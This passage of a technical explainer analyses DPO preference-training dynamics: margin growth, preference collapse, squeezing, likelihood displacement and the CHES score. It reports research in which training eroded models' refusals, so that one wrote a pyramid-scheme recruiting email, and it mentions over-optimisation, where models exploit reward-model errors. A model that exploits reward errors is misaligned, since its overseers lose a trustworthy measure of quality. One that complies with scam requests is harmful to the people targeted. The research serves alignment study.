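Going from a margin of 5 to a margin of 10 takes 144 times as long as reaching 5 did. When the margin $m$ is large, it is close to $\log(ct)$, so doubling the training time $t$ adds only about 0.69 to the margin.

The odds between the two responses grow much faster than the margin $m$, because they are the exponential of $m/\beta$ and so roughly proportional to $(ct)^{1/\beta}$. At β = 0.1 that is the tenth power of training time, so each doubling of training time multiplies the odds by about a thousand. The margin can therefore look almost flat on a training chart while the odds are still changing by orders of magnitude.

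β has a large effect on how long all this takes. Take a gap of 20 nats. At β = 0.1 it corresponds to a margin of 2, and at β = 0.5 to a margin of 10. The constant $c$ contains β², so it is 25 times as large in the second case, but reaching the gap still takes about 105 times as long. Fisch and colleagues make the general point that β can slow the approach to the degenerate solution but "cannot alter the final destination".

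In practice, a large enough β can limit the gap by slowing its growth. In the toy problem, a gap of 5 nats is enough to make one response overwhelmingly likely. At β = 0.1, that gap corresponds to a margin of 0.5, where the gradient weight is still 0.38. At β = 10, it corresponds to a margin of 50, which an isolated pair under gradient flow would reach at a $ct$ of about 5 × 10²¹. The claim that DPO ignores β is correct for the optimum, but it would be false for any feasible run at β = 10.

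A weak opposing force can also keep the margin finite, because increasing an already large margin barely lowers the loss. With an added penalty of $0.0005\,m^2$, for example, the total loss on an isolated pair would be lowest at a margin of about 5.25. Fisch and colleagues rely on the same property in a version of DPO with an extra KL penalty. Increasing already large rewards to infinity barely lowers the DPO part of the loss, so finite rewards that keep the model closer to the reference model can give a lower total loss.

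### What happens with many separable pairs

The single pair behaves like logistic regression on separable data. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that on such data, gradient descent without regularisation keeps making the parameters larger while their direction settles. If DPO's margins are linear in the parameters, the final direction is the one that makes the smallest margin as large as possible for a given total change in the parameters. The direction settles only logarithmically as the loss falls.

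The theorem separates two changes late in training. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the optimiser as mostly increasing the parameters' size while slowly rotating their direction. Rotation can change which response the model ranks higher. Growth in size scales up all the margins without changing the rankings, so it affects only the model's confidence. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2018) notes that the boundary between the two classes keeps moving long after the model classifies every training example correctly, so late training does more than scale up the margins.

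This helps explain how a model can rank new pairs as well as ever while its confidence gets worse. Suppose it ranks 78 per cent of new pairs correctly and gives every pair a margin of the same size, positive or negative. The average loss is lowest, at 0.53, when that size is 1.27. At a size of 5 the loss is 1.11, though the model ranks the same pairs correctly. Soudry and colleagues found that continued training can be beneficial even while the validation loss rises. The Zephyr run looks like a case of margins growing too large, since its evaluation loss was higher than if the model had given both responses in every pair even odds.

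*Gradient Methods Never Overfit On Separable Data* (2020) is more reassuring. It proves an upper bound on the error rate on new examples, and the bound falls as training steps and training examples increase. However, the bound covers only whether answers are right or wrong, and the proof assumes that the whole population is separable, not just the training set. Preference data violate that assumption wherever judges disagree about the same pair.

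### What Adam changes

The logarithmic growth result applies to plain gradient descent. Adam and its variant AdamW divide each step by the square root of a running average of squared gradients. If the gradients shrink across all pairs, this divisor shrinks too, which can offset the effect on step size.

At a common setting, the running average keeps 99.9 per cent of its value from one step to the next, so its square root can fall by at most about 0.05 per cent per step. At large margins the gradient weight is close to $e^{-m}$, so it falls by the same 0.05 per cent when the margin rises by 0.0005. If an isolated pair's margin grows by less than 0.0005 per step, the square root falls as fast as the weight and the steps stay near full size. If the margin grows faster, the steps shrink until the two fall at the same rate. In both cases, the margin ends up growing at a steady rate.

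At Adam's maximum steady rate of 0.0005 per step, the margin takes 2,000 steps to grow by one unit, whether from 5 to 6 or from 9 to 10. With plain gradient descent, growing from 9 to 10 takes about 54 times as long as growing from 5 to 6. Adam therefore removes much of the slowing that the DPO weight would otherwise cause, at least when all the pairs are easy and the learning rate stays constant.

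Other things also slow the margin's growth in real training runs. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end. Adam adds a small constant to the denominator, often $10^{-8}$, which stops the compensation once the gradients become that small, and AdamW pulls the parameters towards zero. Pairs that the model still ranks wrongly keep the running average high for any parameters they share with the easy pairs, so the easy pairs' effect on those parameters does shrink.

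### Extreme odds without overconfidence

A model can have extreme odds even when its margin is exactly right. Go back to the pair for which 80 per cent of judges prefer the first response. The loss is lowest at $\sigma(m) = 0.8$, where the margin is $\log 4$. With β at 0.1, the gap is ten times that, or 13.9 nats, and training has multiplied the odds by $4^{10}$, about a million. In general, the best odds are

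$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

If the reference model gives the two responses equal odds, their optimal shares of the probability that they have between them are as follows:

| Judges who prefer the first response | Its share at β = 0.1 | Its share at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 60% | 52% |
| 60% | 98.3% | 69% |
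| 80% | 99.9999% | 94% |
| 90% | over 99.9999% | 98.8% |

Preference collapse occurs when a modest majority among the judges becomes near-certainty in what the model writes. At β = 0.1, the model almost never writes a response that 40 per cent of judges prefer. How often the model writes each response matches the share of judges who prefer it only if β = 1 and the reference model starts with equal odds.

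DPO shares this effect with RLHF. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that the two objectives have the same optimal policy whenever the best-fitting rewards are finite, even if the Bradley-Terry model doesn't describe the judges' preferences. The collapse comes from maximising reward with only a light penalty, so it isn't a sign that DPO has overfitted the labels.

Whether the model is overconfident depends on what confidence means. Its preference confidence of 0.8 is calibrated because it matches the share of judges who prefer the response. Its response odds of a million to one are a policy for choosing what to write, and they need not match that share. They are overconfident if read as the chance that an answer is true. Suppose the responses are the letters A and B in a test, and the answers favoured by 80 per cent of judges are right 80 per cent of the time. A model at the optimum would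 give those answers a probability of nearly 1 and be wrong on a fifth of them.

With one label per pair, the model can also become overconfident in the preference itself. The true $p$ is still 0.8, but a model that memorises each label pushes $\sigma(m)$ towards 1. This overconfidence adds to the effect of the exponent 1/β on the odds.

A larger β would reduce both effects. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) argues that DPO needs a large β to avoid overfitting to the reward, but that a large β introduces a high bias. A model kept that close to the reference model may fail to learn preferences that the data support.

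### Two probabilities, one constraint

The loss depends only on the odds between the two responses. If both responses become ten times less likely, their ratio, the margin and the loss all stay the same. In the Canberra example, final probabilities of 0.003 and 0.00006 would give the same margin as 0.03 and 0.0006, even though the preferred response would be much less likely than it was before training.

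*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) argues that the DPO and IPO losses can keep the ratio of the two responses' probabilities near its value under the reference model, but don't keep either probability near its own starting value. When the data have too few comparisons, many different policies are optimal, which the paper concludes is another reason the KL penalty fails.

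In an example from the appendix of Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, a model can give three responses, and the judges compare only the first two. The comparison fixes the ratio of those two responses' probabilities, but the third can have any probability from zero to almost 1, so there are many solutions. If comparisons linked all three, the ratios would determine every probability, since the total has to be 1. Datasets for language models usually compare only two responses to a prompt, a tiny fraction of the possible ones.

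The DPO loss recovers the single optimal policy of the KL-penalised objective when the comparisons cover every response the reference model could write. When there are only a few pairs per prompt, the loss does not directly constrain other responses, and the resulting policy depends on the starting point, the optimiser and how the network shares parameters between responses.

These influences can lower the probability of the preferred response. Fisch and colleagues study a simple model that ignores word order and gives each token one score. For a single pair of responses that have equal length but differ in the counts of more than one token, they prove that an upper bound on the preferred response's probability falls during training. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* constructs an example with a restricted set of policies, in which DPO makes every response in the preference data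 less likely than it was under the reference model. Because of the restriction, the model has to extrapolate to responses outside the data and wrongly gives them high implicit rewards. Both examples are artificial, but they show that the margin can grow while the preferred response becomes less likely.

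## What happens to the other probabilities when a response is pushed down

Every DPO update pushes the preferred response up, so a fall in its probability needs an explanation. Several papers start from a gradient that explodes as the rejected response becomes rare. Feng, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of DPO*, give the fullest version. They write $x_1$ for the preferred response's probability divided by its probability under the reference model, and $x_2$ for the same ratio for the rejected response. The loss depends only on these two numbers, and its slopes are

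$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x_1} = -\frac{\beta\,\sigma(-m)}{x_1}, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x_2} = \frac{\beta\,\sigma(-m)}{x_2}$$

The slope for the rejected response is larger by a factor of $x_1/x_2 = e^{\Delta}$, which is about 22,000 at a gap of 10 nats. Feng and colleagues conclude that DPO lowers the probability of rejected responses faster than it raises the probability of preferred ones, so models learn to avoid rejected responses but have difficulty learning to produce preferred ones.

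The gradient weight does not stop these slopes from exploding. As $x_2$ shrinks, the weight falls only about as fast as $x_2^{\beta}$, while $1/x_2$ grows much faster at ordinary values of β. With β = 0.1 and $x_1$ fixed at 1, reducing $x_2$ from 1 to $10^{-10}$ lowers the weight from 0.5 to 0.09 but raises the slope for the rejected response from 0.05 to about 91 million.

In *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization*, Houliston, Pace and colleagues (2024) find the same factor in the gradient with respect to the model's parameters. They write each half of DPO's bracket as $\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta/\pi_\theta$ and infer that a response gets stronger updates if its probability is already low. *3D-Properties* (2024) and *InfoPO* (2025) further argue that the enormous push on the rejected response also lowers the probability of the preferred one, because the two share many tokens.

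### Why the factor 1/π cancels

The slopes are correct, but training can't adjust $x_2$ directly. It adjusts parameters, from which the network computes a raw score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}, \qquad \frac{\partial p_l}{\partial z_l} = p_l\,(1-p_l), \qquad \frac{\partial p_l}{\partial z_j} = -p_l\,p_j \quad (j \neq l)$$

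Both derivatives contain $p_l$, the probability of the rejected token. A rare token's probability therefore hardly responds to a change in the logits. Taking the logarithm divides by $p_l$, and the two factors cancel:

$$\frac{\partial \log p_l}{\partial z_l} = 1-p_l, \qquad \frac{\partial \log p_l}{\partial z_j} = -p_j$$

All of these values lie between −1 and 1. As the rejected token becomes rarer, the slope for its own logit approaches 1. DPO multiplies this slope by β and by the gradient weight, so in the example above the push on the rejected logit falls from about 0.05 to 0.009.

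A longer response has more tokens and so more of these slopes, but none of them contains $1/\pi$. The parameter gradients can still be large for other reasons, such as the size of the network's internal activations. Supervised fine-tuning also follows $\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta/\pi_\theta$, so it provides a simple check that the $1/\pi$ cancels. An ordinary 200-token response can have a probability of $10^{-105}$, so without the cancellation the first step would be $10^{105}$ times larger and fine-tuning a language model would be impossible.

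### What remains of the imbalance

DPO treats the two responses unequally, but much less so than the $1/\pi$ argument implies. Suppose the model gives one token in the preferred response a probability of 0.95 and one token in the rejected response a probability of 0.01. The upward push on the first token's logit is proportional to 0.05, and the downward push on the second's is proportional to 0.99. The upward push shrinks as the token's probability approaches 1, but as a rejected token's probability approaches 0, the downward push shrinks only through the gradient weight that both responses share.

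*Rethinking DPO* (2025) makes a related point about the logarithm. Lowering a probability from 0.01 to 0.001 adds 2.3 nats to the gap, whereas raising one from 0.5 to 1 adds only 0.69. This matters most for answers of one or two tokens, because the log-probability of a long response can usually rise by far more than the 22 nats needed for a preference confidence of 0.9 at β = 0.1.

Whether the rejected response really changes faster depends on the units. Take two single-token responses to one prompt, with probabilities $p_w = 0.8$ and $p_l = 0.05$, and let $s$ be the size of a small update, including β and the gradient weight. If DPO adjusts the logits directly, the changes are

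$$\delta\log p_w = s\,(1-p_w+p_l) = 0.25\,s, \qquad \delta\log p_l = -s\,(1+p_w-p_l) = -1.75\,s$$

The rejected response's log-probability falls seven times as fast as the preferred response's rises. But the preferred response gains $0.2s$ in probability, while the rejected one loses only $0.09s$. The slopes in $x_1$ and $x_2$ suggest the opposite, that the rejected response loses more probability than the preferred one gains.

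Feng and colleagues also assume that $x_1$ rises above 1 and $x_2$ falls below it, and conclude that the rejected slope is larger for any pair. But when the model ranks a pair the wrong way relative to the reference model, Δ is negative and the preferred slope is larger. The assumption that $x_1$ rises also excludes the case that most needs explaining, where the preferred response becomes less likely. Their paper is theoretical and leaves experiments to future work.

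### The squeezing effect

A bounded push can still do damage. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, describe what they call the squeezing effect: pushing down an unlikely token moves probability to the token that was already the most likely. They prove it for a simple classifier with a softmax output, in which training changes only the last layer. Pushing down token $y$ changes the logits by

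$$\delta z_j = \eta'\,p_j \quad (j\neq y), \qquad \delta z_y = -\eta'\,(1-p_y)$$

where $\eta'$ is the learning rate multiplied by the squared length of the input's feature vector. Every other logit rises in proportion to the token's current probability, so the leading token's logit rises most.

Suppose the vocabulary has four tokens, A to D, with probabilities 0.6, 0.25, 0.149 and 0.001. The table shows the result of one step with $\eta' = 1$, much larger than in normal training. The last column combines a push up on C with an equal push down on D, as DPO would if C were the preferred response and D the rejected one.

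| Token | Start | Push down D | Push down A | Push up C and push down D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.600 | 0.689 | 0.448 | 0.478 |
| B | 0.250 | 0.202 | 0.358 | 0.199 |
| C | 0.149 | 0.109 | 0.193 | 0.323 |
| D | 0.001 | 0.0002 | 0.001 | 0.0003 |

Pushing down D raises A's probability by 0.089, although D's probability was only 0.001. Almost all of A's gain comes from B and C, which the update did not target. A second identical step would raise A to 0.788, because the push on D is still almost at full strength. Pushing down A instead flattens the distribution and raises both B and C.

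For small steps, a simple rule gives the winners and losers. The log-probability of any token $i$ other than $y$ changes by

$$\delta\log p_i \approx \eta'\,\Big(p_i + p_y - \sum_j p_j^2\Big)$$

The sum of squared probabilities measures how concentrated the distribution is. Here it is 0.445, so when training pushes down D, only A gains, because it is the only token with a probability above 0.444. In a flat distribution, the sum is so small that all the other tokens gain. They also all gain when the token being pushed down is the most likely one, because the sum never exceeds the largest probability.

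Ren and Sutherland prove two of these results for a step of any size: the token being pushed down always loses probability, and the most likely other token always gains it. They add that squeezing is stronger when the distribution is more peaked and when the token being pushed down is less likely.

Pushing down a rejected response can produce extreme probabilities even though DPO's gradient weight shrinks. The update shifts probability towards whichever token is already most likely, correct or not, so it could make a model more confident in a wrong answer as easily as in a right one. When the rejected token is itself the most likely one, the same kind of update reduces confidence.

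The gradient weight does little to prevent squeezing at first, because it starts at one half even for rejected responses to which the model already assigns very low probability. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that process images and text, attributes squeezing to these "easy negatives" and argues that the weight often doesn't reduce their gradient enough.

Ren and Sutherland use the squeezing effect to explain why DPO often works better on-policy, with responses sampled from the model, than off-policy, with responses written by people or other models. Off-policy responses are more likely to contain tokens to which the model assigns low probability, and pushing these down causes more squeezing. The amount of squeezing depends on the probability of each token rather than of the whole response, because squeezing happens separately in each softmax. A long response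 can have a tiny overall probability without containing any unlikely tokens, and pushing it down then causes much less squeezing.

### The toy experiments

*Gradient-Gated DPO* (Mouiche and Bahi, 2026) reproduces five toy cases from Ren and Sutherland's paper. The model is a single-layer classifier with, in most cases, 50 classes. The first is an ordinary update that pushes one class up. The next three each push one class down: a class in a flat distribution, the most probable class in an uneven one, and a class in a low-probability "valley". The fifth uses 1,000 classes, to come closer to the size of a language model's vocabulary.

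In the valley case, Mouiche and Bahi report extreme squeezing but also a nearly frozen update, with a change of only about $3\times10^{-6}$. Both can be true if one class already has almost all the probability. Suppose the leading class has probability 0.9999 and a unit step pushes down a very rare class. Each of the remaining classes loses about 63 per cent of its probability, or one nat in log-probability, but the leading class gains only about 0.00006. Log-probabilities can therefore fall steeply while the chance of any particular output hardly changes.

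The toy cases also show that squeezing is distinct from the exploding gradient. Mouiche and Bahi point out that squeezing depends on the shape of the distribution and can occur without an unusually large gradient, so limiting the gradient's size would not reliably prevent it. Their remedy weakens the push on rejected responses that are already improbable.

The toy cases and the proof push only one class up or down, whereas a DPO update does both at once. The last column of the four-token table includes the push up on C. There, C more than doubles, from 0.149 to 0.323, and A falls instead of rising.

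### Why the preferred response always gains in a table

That result holds in general for a table model, which stores a separate logit for each complete response to a prompt. Both responses belong to the same softmax, so the terms that spread the two pushes over the other logits cancel exactly. A DPO step raises the preferred logit by some amount $s$, lowers the rejected logit by $s$, and leaves the others alone. If $q$ is the combined probability of all other responses, the preferred response's new probability is

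$$p_w' = \frac{p_w}{p_w + e^{-s}\,q + e^{-2s}\,p_l}$$

Without the two exponential factors, the denominator would be the total probability, which is 1. Both factors are less than 1, so the denominator is also less than 1, and the preferred response gains probability no matter how large the step is. The gradient weight affects $s$ but can't make it negative.

The guarantee applies when each prompt appears in only one pair. If a prompt appears in several, the response preferred in one pair can lose probability because it is the rejected response in another, or because another pair raises a competing response more.

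Generating responses one token at a time does not by itself break the guarantee. In a larger table with separate logits for every possible beginning of a response, the pushes cancel wherever the two responses share their opening tokens. At the first difference, the preferred token rises as in the formula above. After that, the two responses use different parts of the table, so the preferred response's remaining tokens are only pushed up. Squeezing occurs in the rejected response's part of the table, but it doesn't affect the preferred response.

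For a single pair, likelihood displacement therefore occurs only if the responses share parameters, so that pushing down the rejected response also changes the preferred one. The responses share parameters in this way in Fisch and colleagues' model, which ignores word order.

In a network, let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the two responses' log-probabilities with respect to all the parameters. A small DPO step moves the parameters in the direction $g_w - g_l$, so

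$$\delta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) \approx s\,\big(\|g_w\|^2 - g_w\!\cdot g_l\big)$$

The first term is the gain from pushing the preferred response up, and the second is the spillover from pushing the rejected one down. The preferred response loses probability when the spillover is larger, which requires the two gradients to point in similar directions and the rejected response's gradient to be longer. The gradient weight is part of $s$, which multiplies the whole expression, so it affects how fast the preferred response's probability changes but not whether it rises or falls.

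### Similar representations

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the term likelihood displacement, explains the spillover through the model's internal vectors. At each position, the model turns the text so far into a vector called the hidden embedding, $h$. Each token $i$ in the vocabulary also has its own vector, the unembedding $W_i$, and the token's logit is the inner product $W_i\cdot h$.

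If the preferred and rejected responses are single tokens, both logits depend on the same $h$. A DPO step moves $h$ in the direction $W_{y_w} - W_{y_l}$. Any token whose unembedding points in that direction gains, and it may gain more than the preferred token.

An invented example in which the hidden embedding is a single number, $h$, shows how this can go wrong. Each token has a position on a scale, with "Never" at −2, "No" at −1 and "Yes" at +1. A token's logit is its position times $h$, plus a constant. Training on a pair where "No" is preferred to "Never" increases $h$, because "No" is 1 higher on the scale. If $h$ goes up by 1, the logits of "Never" and "No" fall by 2 and 1, while that of "Yes" rises by 1. Starting from probabilities of 0.05, 0.85 and 0.10, "Never" falls to 0.01, "No" falls to 0.53 and "Yes" rises to 0.46. The loss has gone down because "No" is now more likely relative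 to "Never", but the model has also become much more likely to answer "Yes".

Razin and colleagues found the same pattern in real language models. They prompted each model to say whether it agreed with a statement, using one-token answers. After one epoch of supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers, they trained each model with DPO on a single prompt, and repeated this for ten prompts. The table gives the lowest average probability that the preferred token reached during training.

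| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of the preferred token | Tokens that gained most |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | forms of "Yes" and "No" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | forms of "yes" and "no", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never", forms of "sure" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | other forms of "yes" |

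In the last row, "Yes" lost nearly all its probability to variants such as a lower-case "yes" or one with a space in front. Razin and colleagues call this kind of displacement benign because the model's answer still means the same thing. They call displacement catastrophic when the probability goes to tokens with a different or opposite meaning, which happened most when the two training tokens were similar in meaning. They attribute this to subtracting one similar vector from another, which removes much of what the two have in common, so the remaining direction may have little to do with the preferred token's meaning.

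These experiments also rule out some simpler explanations of displacement. It does not require many training examples or long responses, since it occurred with one prompt and one-token responses. It also occurred without the initial fine-tuning and with IPO in place of DPO. The IPO result is expected, because the theory covers a family of losses that depend on the difference between the two log-probabilities.

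Squeezing alone can't explain the results either. In these runs the preferred token started with most of the probability. If only the output layer had been learning, pushing down a less likely token would have made the preferred token more likely. Instead, its probability fell by up to 0.96, so changes in the hidden embedding must have outweighed the gains that the table model guarantees.

### The CHES score

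Longer responses have a hidden embedding at every position. Razin and colleagues prove that the preferred response tends to lose more probability when its embeddings have large inner products with those of the rejected response, and less when they have large inner products with one another. Each product has a coefficient between −2 and 2 that depends on the model's predictions at the two positions. The coefficients were mostly positive in the models and datasets they examined, so they set them all to 1. The result is the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

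$$\mathrm{CHES} = H_w\!\cdot H_l - \|H_w\|^2$$

$H_w$ is the sum of the hidden embeddings over the preferred response, and $H_l$ is the same sum over the rejected one. The score is the expression for the change in the preferred response's log-probability, with the sign reversed and hidden embeddings in place of full gradients. A high score therefore predicts that this log-probability will fall.

To test the prediction, Razin and colleagues scored every pair in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. They then trained a model separately on each of five groups of 512 pairs, ranging from the lowest scores to the highest. In every model tested, the higher a group's scores, the more displacement training caused. Preferred responses became much less likely after training on the highest-scoring pairs and more likely after training on the lowest-scoring ones. Two other measures of similarity,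 the edit distance between the responses and the inner product of their final hidden embeddings, did not predict displacement. Experiments with a second dataset, AlpacaFarm, gave similar results.

This is good evidence that the score predicts displacement, but some of its success may come from response length. Razin and colleagues note that the rejected response is often the longer one in high-scoring pairs. They trace this to the hidden embeddings of current models, which nearly always have positive inner products. In the extreme case where all embeddings are the same vector of length 1, the score for responses of $T_w$ and $T_l$ tokens is $T_w(T_l - T_w)$. A preferred response of 100 tokens and a rejected one of 150 would then score 5,000, and swapping them would give −7,500, regardless of content. The comparison with other measures did not include the simple difference in length. In a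 later experiment on refusals, Razin and colleagues used a length-corrected version of the score, and pairs of two refusals still tended to score higher than pairs with one.

### From toy models to trained networks

The theory behind CHES simplifies the network by treating every hidden embedding as a free parameter that training can move independently of the rest. In a real model, the same layers compute all the embeddings, so an update for one text also changes the embeddings of others. Ren and Sutherland represent this sharing with a matrix that measures how strongly an update on one text affects the predictions on another. They assume the matrix changes slowly during fine-tuning, but concede that treating it as constant may be too strong an assumption for language models.

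Their proof of squeezing goes further by keeping the features fixed. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses the same setting, arguing that several of its phenomena also appear in fine-tuning real language models. This resemblance is weaker evidence than it seems, because different mechanisms can produce the same effects. For example, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) attributes the falling log-probabilities of both responses to squeezing, but spillover between similar hidden embeddings would also lower both.

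The two accounts differ over where the probability goes. Squeezing favours the tokens that were already most likely. In Razin and colleagues' account, the gains depend on the direction between the preferred and rejected tokens' unembeddings, and may go to a token that was unlikely before. For long responses, they found it hard to characterise which texts gain probability or whether the displacement is benign. To tell the two accounts apart, an experiment has to track the most likely tokens and some unrelated responses as well as the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses.

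## Training runs that track both responses

Ren and Sutherland ran DPO on Pythia and Qwen models and tracked the log-probabilities of the preferred response, the rejected response and the model's greedy output, which is the text a model writes if it always takes the most likely next token. The preferred and rejected responses both became less likely during training, while the greedy output became more likely. Ren's thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, describes these trends as an unexpected behaviour of DPO and gives two examples of output that degenerated into nonsense.

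The rise of the greedy output is good evidence for squeezing, though spillover between similar responses could still explain part of the fall in the other two curves. The fall in both curves was already well known, and Razin and colleagues list six papers from 2024 that report it.

Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) later looked at how early the fall begins. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* compares a language model before and after a single step of gradient descent. When the step used only one pair, the preferred response and a response similar to it in meaning became more likely, the rejected response became less likely, and most others hardly changed. When the step used a whole dataset of pairs, many of the preferred responses became less likely. Kim and colleagues attribute this to similarities in meaning between responses, which cause the update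 for one pair to change the probabilities of responses in another.

A gradient weight that shrinks later can't prevent displacement that begins at the first step. The single-pair result is compatible with the experiments in which the probability of "Yes" or "No" collapsed after training on one prompt. Whether a pair lowers the probability of its own preferred response depends on how similarly the network represents the two responses. Those experiments used closely related words, and they also ran for many more steps.

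### Pairs that differ in a few tokens

*Smaug* (Pal et al., 2024) offered an early explanation, proposing that a small edit distance between the two responses causes the preferred one to lose probability. Edit distance is the number of changes needed to turn one response into the other.

When two worked solutions to a sum differ only in one wrong digit, DPO's upward push on the correct solution and downward push on the wrong one cancel before that digit. After it, DPO raises the probability of each token in the context with the correct digit and lowers the probability of the same token in the context with the wrong one. A network will process those contexts almost identically, so the rest of the correct solution can easily become less likely.

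On UltraFeedback, Razin and colleagues found that edit distance predicted displacement poorly. They grouped the pairs by edit distance, and training made the preferred responses more likely in almost every group, with only minor decreases in the rest. This is weaker evidence against the original proposal, because a general chat dataset may contain few pairs as close as two solutions that differ in one digit. Their experiments with one-token answers also don't rule out that long shared text makes displacement worse.

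### When training to refuse makes a model comply

In the clearest case of harm, Razin and colleagues tried to make two chat models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, better at refusing unsafe requests. They took unsafe prompts from SORRY-Bench and sampled two responses to each from the model they were about to train. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not. If only one was a refusal, it became the preferred response. If both or neither were refusals, a reward model picked the preferred one. They trained on 85 per cent of the prompts and kept the rest for testing.

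Both models already refused most requests, so in more than 70 per cent of the pairs both responses were refusals. DPO then trained the models to prefer one refusal to another. On the training prompts, the refusal rate fell from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent for Gemma and from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent for Llama, with similar drops on the test prompts. One prompt was a request for an email recruiting retired women to a pyramid scheme. Before training, Llama gave two polite refusals, and afterwards it wrote the email.

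The average log-probability of the preferred responses fell by 59 nats for Gemma and 48 for Llama. A fall of 59 nats makes a response about 10²⁵ times less likely. Both responses in each pair were sampled from the model being trained, so on-policy data doesn't protect against displacement when the two responses are alike.

Razin and colleagues repeated the training on other data. One version kept only the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores. Another used "gold" responses, written by a varied set of other models and labelled by human raters.

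| Training data for DPO | Change in preferred log-probability, Gemma | Change in preferred log-probability, Llama | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | fell sharply |
| Lowest 5% by CHES score | −45.7 | −27.7 | rose |
| Gold responses | +54.6 | +24.9 | did not fall |

On the filtered pairs, the log-probabilities of the preferred responses still fell by 46 and 28 nats, yet the models refused more often than before training. A large fall is therefore a poor predictor of behaviour, which depends on whether the lost probability goes to other refusals or to compliance. Much of it went to compliance when training used all the pairs. With the filtered pairs, most of it presumably went to differently worded refusals, although the log-probabilities of the preferred responses can't confirm this.

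Most of the filtered pairs matched a refusal with a compliant answer, so the rejected response was an example of what the training was meant to remove. Pairs of two refusals were harmful, and training only on pairs of two compliant answers also lowered the refusal rate.

### Quality against distance from the reference model

A larger set of runs measured output quality as the model moved away from the reference model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They first used supervised fine-tuning on this task, then trained the models for one epoch on 92,000 preference pairs, with seven values of β. At several points during the epoch, each model summarised 256 held-out posts. GPT-4 compared these summaries with the ones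 in the dataset, and the researchers recorded the share of comparisons that the model won.

The win rate rose with KL divergence up to a point and then fell. Earlier work had found this pattern, called over-optimisation, in RLHF when a language model exploits errors in its reward model. In the DPO runs, the 1-billion-parameter model reached much higher KL values and showed signs of over-optimisation almost immediately, while the largest model was less prone to it. Rafailov and colleagues found similar curves with Gemma2-2b, another open model, on a dialogue dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness.

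Their curves follow a formula that Gao and colleagues (2023) had fitted to RLHF, with win rates in place of reward scores:

$$\text{quality} \approx d\,(a - b\log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the model and the data. Quality peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$, and further movement lowers it. The formula had half the error of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in $d$ did about as well. The data therefore support a peak, but not this specific formula.

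At some settings, quality peaked after a quarter of the epoch (about 180 updates with batches of 128 pairs) and then declined, while KL kept rising. The paper is inconsistent about which settings these were. In the main text they are the ones with a wide KL budget, meaning a small β, but in a caption for the two smaller models they are the ones with a low budget. The main text fits the other results better, because the runs that moved furthest from the reference model were the ones past the peak.

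Quality declined during the first epoch, when the model trains on each pair at most once, so repeatedly raising the same pair's margin can't be the cause. The cause must be something that updates on different pairs have in common. One candidate is response length, which predicted much of how far a sampled summary's log-probability had moved from the reference model, especially in the smaller models. But length doesn't fully explain the decline, since a version of the training that corrected for it still over-optimised.

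For DPO, neither the loss nor the share of pairs that the model ranked correctly was clearly related to the win rate. A model can therefore get better at classifying preferences without writing better responses.

### Is a falling preferred response what one should expect?

*From r to Q\** (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) argues that it is. As Rafailov and colleagues restate the argument, developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses, so the reference model produces responses much like them. An average over preferred responses is then close to an average over the reference model's own samples, for which

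$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right] = -\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big) \le 0$$

Any change from the reference model lowers this average. Suppose the reference model gives two good responses a probability of 0.5 each, and training changes these to 0.8 and 0.2. The log-probability of the first rises by 0.47 nats and that of the second falls by 0.92, so the average falls by 0.22 nats, even though the model still produces only good responses.

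The argument works less well when the preferred responses differ systematically from what the reference model usually writes. In that case, their average log-probability could rise. If both responses in each pair are samples from the reference model, the identity applies to the average over the two. For new pairs of this kind, the average change in the preferred response's log-probability is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\bar\Delta - \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big)$$

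where $\bar\Delta$ is the average log-ratio gap. With an average gap of 20 nats, the preferred response becomes less likely on average only if the divergence exceeds 10 nats. A fall is thus possible but not inevitable, and it means that the model has changed a great deal relative to how well it has separated the pairs.

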